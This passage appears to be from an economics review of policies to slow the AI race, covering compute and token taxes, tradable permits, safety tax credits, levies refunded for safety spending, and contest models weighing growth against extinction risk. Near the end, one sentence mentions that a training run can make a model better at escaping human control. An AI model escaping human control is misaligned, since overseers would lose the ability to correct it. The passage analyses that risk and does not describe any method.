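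Irwin and colleagues also compare token taxes with a tax on compute. If a company finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the arithmetic, its compute tax halves but its token tax stays the same. They therefore prefer the token tax as a measure of the work AI takes over from people, and they consider the compute tax a greater risk to innovation. Someone who wants to slow the race might prefer the compute tax for that reason, since it also covers training.

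Electricity taxes also apply to training, but they are small at the rates under discussion. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For an Nvidia H100 chip drawing 0.7 kilowatts all year, about its maximum, the tax would be $320, or 1% of the chip's $30,000 price.

A profits tax would currently collect nothing from some leading labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. The Sanders tax avoids this problem because companies would pay it in stock. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* says it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts. But if the public owned half of every lab, it would share the losses as well as the gains. In the basic models, the labs' effort would then stay the same unless the public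 fund used its shares to press for restraint.

The tax code already makes the AI race cheaper for companies. Ramzanali points to sales-tax exemptions for data centres and to rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment early. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. Ending the breaks for AI equipment would make compute more expensive without a new tax.

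Faivre and Cen add a political argument for using the tax system. Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Tax authorities also already have auditors, and the revenue could pay for more AI oversight.

### Tradable compute permits

A regulator can also fix the total amount of compute and let companies trade permits to use it. Bornstein and Bedi propose such permits to save energy and help smaller companies. Even a free permit makes compute more expensive, because a company that uses the permit gives up the money it could get by selling it. In the simplest case of their model, a company's compute use is proportional to 1/√(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the cost of running a unit of compute and *b* is the price of a permit. If a permit costs three times as much as running the compute,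 the company uses half as much compute as it would without permits.

Their model has one company with no rivals, but the idea also applies to a contest. Suppose a regulator issues permits for 0.8 units of effort in the lottery with values of 8 and 2. The permits trade at a price of 1, which has the same effect as a 100% tax. Total effort halves to 0.8, and the strong side still wins 80% of the time. An equal cap of 0.4 on each side would also hold total effort to 0.8, but it would cut the strong side's chance of winning to 50%.

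That calculation assumes neither side manipulates the permit market. With only a few labs, the leader might buy permits just to keep them from a rival.

Bornstein and Bedi's own scheme would do little to slow racing. It covers inference, the compute that finished models use to serve customers, but not training, because they fear that a cap on training would harm research. A lab short of permits could therefore move its chips from serving customers to training. The scheme also bases each company's allowance on how much compute it already uses. A company that just meets the official energy-efficiency benchmark would normally get enough permits to continue as before, and a more efficient one could expand.

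### Credits for safety research

Subsidies for safety are politically easier than taxes on speed. In its *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% tax credit for qualifying spending above the previous year's level. A lab would have to publish its findings, with some redactions for security, and maintain a publicly available risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

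ARI argues that commercial pressure crowds out safety work. It cites OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing budget to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later.

The rule about the previous year keeps the government from paying for research that labs would do anyway, but it weakens the incentive. For a lab whose safety budget grows every year, an extra $1 million earns a credit of $250,000 now but raises next year's baseline by $1 million, which cuts that year's credit by $250,000. The rule also rewards erratic spending. A lab that spent $100 million every year would earn nothing after the first year, while one that spent $200 million every other year would collect $50 million each time. A fixed baseline, or an average over several years, would reduce both problems.

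A credit against income tax is also worth little to a lab that owes no income tax. Unless the government paid the credit in cash, an unprofitable lab would have to wait until it made a profit to use it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), combine a tax credit for safety research with incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products. They argue that the tax code can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters to a government that fears losing to China. The main weakness of such credits as a way to slow a race is that they don't make it more expensive to develop AI quickly. If Gan's model is right, labs would respond to the extra safety by racing somewhat harder.

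Their third measure does penalise dangerous behaviour financially. The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. Labs would lose only the tax breaks they had received, so the measure would do little to deter those that had received few.

### A levy that pays for safety

A levy on racing with a refund for safety spending would make racing more expensive and safety cheaper. Suppose labs owe 25% of what they spend on capability research, and each can get its levy back, dollar for dollar, by spending on safety. Every $100 of capability research then costs a lab $125, whether the extra $25 goes to the government or to safety research.

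The table applies this to the lottery with values of 8 and 2, assuming that safety spending doesn't help a lab win and that labs would spend nothing on it without the refund. The labs' total outlay after refunds is 1.60 in every row.

| A 25% levy on capability spending | Actual capability spending | Actual safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| No levy | 1.60 | 0 |
| Government keeps the levy | 1.28 | 0 |
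| Each lab recovers its own levy through safety spending | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Labs divide all the revenue in proportion to safety spending | 1.42 | 0.18 |
| Each lab recovers its own levy by relabelling capability research | 1.60 | 0 |

Letting each lab recover only its own levy works better than a shared fund. When two labs share the revenue, racing becomes only 12.5% more expensive, the same as with an equal rebate. The shared fund also creates a second, smaller contest, in which each lab spends just enough on safety to compete for the money.

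Labs can defeat the levy completely just by relabelling a fifth of their capability budgets as "safety". The two labs would then report 1.28 of capability spending and 0.32 of safety spending, exactly as honest labs would, while still spending as much on capability as before. A regulator who relied on the reported figures would conclude that the policy had worked.

The two kinds of research can be hard to tell apart. ARI's eight qualifying areas include robustness and human–AI collaboration, and progress in either could also make a product more attractive. ARI's publication rule would help, because a lab that has to publish a useful method can't keep the advantage to itself. Auditors with access to labs' chip-use records could also check the reports, though they would still have to judge what each experiment was for.

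Labs that already do a lot of safety research could recover the levy without changing anything, so racing would cost them no more than before. Refunding only additional safety spending would prevent this, but it would bring back the problem with baselines.

Bornstein and Bedi suggest that a lab pay a deposit before developing a model and get it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set period. The deposit doesn't depend on how the lab labels its spending. This scheme could work for harms that are common and easy to trace. It is much weaker against catastrophe, since a lab can lose no more than its deposit and may be ruined by the disaster anyway.

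### Relocation, adoption and other uses of compute

The most serious objection to a compute tax is that labs would move. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that an American tax would send investment abroad and do little to slow AI worldwide. It says companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centres. In the usual lottery, a 25% tax on both sides would lower total effort from 1.60 to 1.28. The same tax on the strong side alone would lower it only to 1.52, and would reduce that side's chance of winning from 80% to 76%.

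Irwin and colleagues reply that a token tax can be based on where the customer is, so a company gains nothing by moving its data centre. This protects the revenue, but it doesn't help with training, which has no customer. A charge on chips would be harder to escape because most chips come from a few suppliers. An export fee would also reach foreign buyers, but it would give them another reason to develop their own chips.

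ITIF also warns that more expensive compute would slow the spread of AI, especially among small firms, and hold back productivity. Irwin and colleagues would exempt small companies and wait to impose the tax until AI was already transforming the economy. Waiting makes sense if the tax is meant to replace lost revenue, but a tax meant to slow a race has to take effect while the race is still under way.

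The same chips also help develop drugs, forecast the weather and detect fraud. A tax on all compute would burden that work along with the race. A tax on only very large training runs would spare most of that work, but a lab might then split its training into smaller runs. The House bill exempts some research and nonprofit work, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Exemptions like these would give labs another way to avoid the tax, by labeling their capability research as exempt work.

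## Whether less spending is better when the race produces innovation

Lobbyists' spending seldom helps anyone outside the contest. AI labs' spending may give outsiders better medicines and software, but it may also endanger them. Whether cutting that spending is worthwhile depends on the size of both effects.

### What the last unit of effort adds

Suppose two equal rivals compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth *v*. Each spends *v*/4, so total effort, *X*, is *v*/2. The last unit of effort is worth 1 to the rival that makes it, but that gain comes entirely from lowering the other rival's chance of winning. The prize is only a transfer from society's point of view, because one of the two gets it anyway, but the effort uses people and machines that could have done something else.

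Let *B*(*X*) be what outsiders gain from total effort and *D*(*X*) what they lose. Leaving out the prize, society's net gain is *B*(*X*) − *D*(*X*) − *X*. A small cut in effort therefore helps only if

*B*′(*X*) − *D*′(*X*) < 1 at *X* = *v*/2,

where *B*′ and *D*′ are outsiders' extra gain and extra loss from the last unit.

With a prize of 8, total effort is 4. The table works out three cases.

| Outsiders' gain and loss | Net benefit to outsiders from the last unit | Society's net gain with effort of 4 | With effort of 3 | Best level of effort | Policy that produces it |
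|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 2√*X* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 | 1 | 300% tax |
| Gain 6√*X* | 1.5 | 8 | 7.39 | 9 | 56% subsidy |
| Gain 6√*X*, lose *X*²/10 | 0.7 | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.28 | 22% tax |

In the third case, outsiders gain 12 from the research and lose only 1.6, yet a small cut still helps because the last unit of effort adds little. But reducing effort below about 2.6 would leave society worse off than having no policy.

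In a race to innovate, the last unit of effort often only makes the discovery come sooner. Suppose the rivals care about who is first but not about when, and the average wait for a discovery is 12/*X* years, where *X* is total effort. With a total effort of 4, the wait is three years, and one more unit would shorten it by about seven months. If the prize were three times as large, total effort would rise to 12 and the wait would fall to one year, so one more unit would save only about a month. If the discovery is worth 5 a year to outsiders, the extra unit is worth 3 to them in the first race but only 0.38 in the second. Whether a subsidy or a tax is justified can therefore depend on how fast the race already is, even when the discovery is the same, with the case for a tax stronger in a faster race.

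### When effort changes the prize

The condition above assumes that the prize is fixed. In Chung's model, the prize grows with total effort, so each rival's research partly benefits the other. In one example, two rivals compete for a prize worth 2√*X*, where *X* is their total effort. Their combined gain would be highest, at 1, if they spent 1 in total. Instead they spend 2.25 and gain 0.75. As the number of rivals grows, total effort approaches 4 and their combined gain approaches 0.

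The rivals overspend because each wants a better chance of winning. When their total effort is 1, a little more effort adds as much to the prize as it costs, so their combined gain hardly changes, but the rival who makes that effort becomes more likely to win.

Rivals spend too little only if effort has a weak effect on who wins. In Chung's example, this happens when outspending a rival three to one gives less than about a 63% chance of winning. If it gives a 61% chance, total effort is 0.81, which is too little.

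Chung counts only the contestants' gains. When the two rivals spend 2.25, the last unit of spending adds 0.67 to the prize. If that unit also brings outsiders more than 0.33, a small cut in spending would harm society, even though the rivals would be better off.

A research race can also end with no winner. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Productive and unproductive competition*, compare a discovery's value to the winner with its value to society. Suppose the discovery is worth 8 to the winner, and the chance that someone makes it is *X*/(3 + *X*), where *X* is the rivals' total spending. By the paper's equations, each of two rivals spends 1.5, which gives a 50% chance of success. This is too little only if the discovery is worth more than 12 to society. If it is worth 10, the rivals still spend too much, because part of each one's spending only takes the discovery away from the other.

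### Patent races

Firms competing in research can face the same incentives as firms competing in lobbying. If each firm's chance of making a discovery in any month is proportional to its spending, its chance of being first equals its share of total spending, as in a lottery contest. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identified the conditions under which this holds for patent races and for the research tournaments that Fullerton and McAfee studied. Under those conditions, lottery contests, patent races and research tournaments give contestants the same payoffs, so contestants behave the same way in all three.

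Lobbying contests and research contests are equivalent in the contestants' payoffs, so economists can apply results about effort in lobbying to research. But the equivalence doesn't cover effects on anyone else, so they can't conclude from it that research effort is waste.

Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2012) show in *Strategically Equivalent Contests* that rivals can benefit from each other's research without changing what they spend, so spending figures alone don't settle the question either. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 8, and each spends 2 and expects to gain 2. If every unit one rival spends also saves the other 0.5, whoever wins, each still spends 2 but expects to gain 3.

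Whether rivals do too much research or too little depends heavily on what the loser gets. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) compares two extreme cases of a race between two equal firms, one where the loser gets nothing and one where the loser can copy the discovery immediately at no cost.

| What the loser gets | Each firm's effort | Effort that would maximise joint profit | Average wait | Wait that would maximise joint profit |
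|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 | 0.085 | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
| A free copy | 0.073 | 0.129 | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |

When the loser gets nothing, both firms do too much research because each firm's research hurts its rival. They do too little if copying is free, since each would like the other to pay for the discovery. Doraszelski proves that the change from too much research to too little comes when losing is worth as much as still being in the race.

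In the first case, a planner could lead both firms to choose the best level of research by giving the loser about 31% of the total reward, without limiting effort. For AI, that would mean making second place more valuable, for example through licensing, rather than making research more expensive.

Copying may not discourage research as much as the second case suggests. In the laboratory races in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested more after benefiting from spillovers in the previous round, and they invested most when tied.

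Doraszelski's comparison leaves out customers and other industries. To show how much they can matter, Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations by Mansfield and colleagues, in which the median return was 56% for society and 25% for the innovator. This gap favours more research, but the figures are returns on whole projects rather than on the last dollar spent in a race. Some research also has negative spillovers, as when firms do it only to surround an invention with patents and block improvements by others.

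### Growth against the risk of extinction

*B*′ is hard to compare with *D*′ when the benefit is higher income and the harm is human extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) expresses both in the same units. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000, or about six times average consumption. A 1% risk that everyone dies is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption.

Jones uses made-up risks to illustrate the trade-off between higher consumption and extinction. If each further year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, the gain outweighs the risk and society should continue. If the risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, so society should stop at once.

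In the 1% case, life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so at some point the risk is no longer worth taking. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should keep taking the risk for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Under a standard alternative assumption, that consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, society should stop after 4.5 years. People would then be 57% richer, and the total risk of extinction would be 4%.

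Jones also considers a single gamble that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. When well-being has a limit, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in the main example is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if AI also halved death rates, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

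The model is about whether to use AI at all, not how fast rival labs should develop it. It also leaves out safety research, which could make waiting worthwhile. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would disagree.

Later work has begun to fill these gaps. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to Jones's model, and a correction in August 2025 found that some pause is best in certain cases. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones listed a new paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. The amount could be large. By the earlier figures, the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth about $10 million, so spending that actually removed a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to that person.

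### Slower adoption of a risky technology

Waiting is more attractive if people learn about the danger in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it will. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back.

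In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous at the start, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Half of the sectors using it could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what those sectors produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%.

The best policy is to start with the sectors that would suffer least if the technology went wrong and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress should instead speed up adoption.

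Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. However, Acemoglu and Lensman study the use of a technology whose progress is given, not a race to develop it. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that if people learn mainly by using it, early trials in a few sectors could be worthwhile.

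### The arguments for and against curbs

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that compute is an intermediate good, which firms use to make other things. A tax on it raises the price of everything firms make with AI. According to a well-known result by Diamond and Mirrlees, a government that needs revenue should tax final goods instead.

That result is about raising revenue, so it doesn't rule out a tax meant to correct a harm. Albrecht therefore also considers spillovers, and suggests that the best tax on compute could be negative. The industry learns from each new generation of chips how to make the next one more cheaply. AI may also resemble steam power or electricity, which led to inventions that their suppliers never expected and could not charge for.

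Albrecht is cautious about both arguments. Nvidia may capture most of the gains from learning to make better chips, in which case those gains aren't spillovers. Albrecht is also sceptical of spillover arguments in general, since anyone can assert that AI greatly benefits or harms others.

Even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. Joshua Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that liability law might be extended. If labs reacted in the same way, vague proposals to curb AI could reduce useful research before any rule took effect.

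Slowing the race doesn't always reduce the danger either. In Gan's model, if nobody learned anything about safety and the danger came only from having a powerful model in use, a slower race would just add months of exposure.

One argument for curbing spending is that it reduces duplicated research. Two labs that train similar models pay twice for much of the same knowledge, and stopping one might delay the benefits only slightly. But rivals don't always duplicate too much work. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, study two firms that choose between a traditional and an innovative research method. They find that the firms make the same choices as a cartel would, but only if both are equally good at exploiting the innovative method.

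The stronger reason for curbs is the danger to other people, most of which a lab has no commercial reason to take into account. Because of this danger, a race can be too fast even if none of the research is duplicated.

Spillovers between labs can slow a race. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its findings on making models more capable, labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Free copying is a problem in Doraszelski's model because it leads to too little research, but in Gan's model doing less research makes everyone safer. Real publication would work less well, because labs release findings late, keep some secret and can't keep findings from foreign rivals.

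The spillover argument seems strongest for the use of existing models, which is where most outsiders get their benefits. It is weaker for spending that only brings the next model forward by a few weeks. But Acemoglu and Lensman point out that estimates of the costs and benefits are still extremely uncertain, so this comparison is a judgement.

### Which part of the effort to limit

The choice of tool depends on whether a regulator can separate useful effort from harmful effort. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize of 8 and need both kinds of effort to succeed, as in the earlier model with two required inputs. Each lab spends 1 on each kind. A unit of useful effort benefits outsiders by 2, and a unit of harmful effort harms them by 1.

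| Policy | Total useful effort | Total harmful effort | Society's net gain, leaving out the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Cap of 1 on each lab's total effort | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 100% tax on all effort | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 100% tax on harmful effort | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% subsidy for useful effort | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tax on harmful effort and subsidy for useful effort | 4 | 1 | 2 |

An average unit of effort brings outsiders a net benefit of 0.5, so the condition for a cut holds, and a cap on all effort helps. Taxing only the harmful half helps twice as much, because it leaves the useful half alone. The subsidy does as well as that tax but raises total effort from 4 to 6, so a regulator who judged policies by total spending would wrongly reject it.

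If the two kinds of effort were equally good ways to win, even a small tax on the harmful kind would move all the spending to the useful kind. If useful effort didn't help a lab win at all, as may be true of some safety research, labs would have no competitive reason to do it without a subsidy or a requirement.

A limit on total spending can also fail to address the problem at all. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, as Gan describes it, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Total effort doesn't change with the number of firms, so only a policy that changes how firms use their resources can help.

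In AI, the two kinds of effort are often hard to separate because one training run can make a model better at both designing drugs and escaping human control. A regulator may then have to tax or cap the whole run, and the condition at the start of this section determines whether that is worthwhile. A rigid cap makes most sense if the danger rises sharply beyond some level of capability.

Harm from how people use a finished model is easier to target. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector can produce the best pattern of adoption. In their example with 2.6% growth, suppose a disaster would cause yearly damage worth four times a sector's output. The tax would start at about 71% of output if firms would bear half the damage, and it would be zero if they would bear all of it.

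A uniform tax on every sector would delay adoption of the new technology but couldn't change which sectors adopt it first. If the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for social media companies, a temporary ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors could do more good than a uniform tax.

The right tax also changes over time. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, but the damage it could do grows as the technology improves. With 2.6% growth, the tax in the example initially falls by about 1.4% a year, while with 3.8% growth it falls by only 0.2%.
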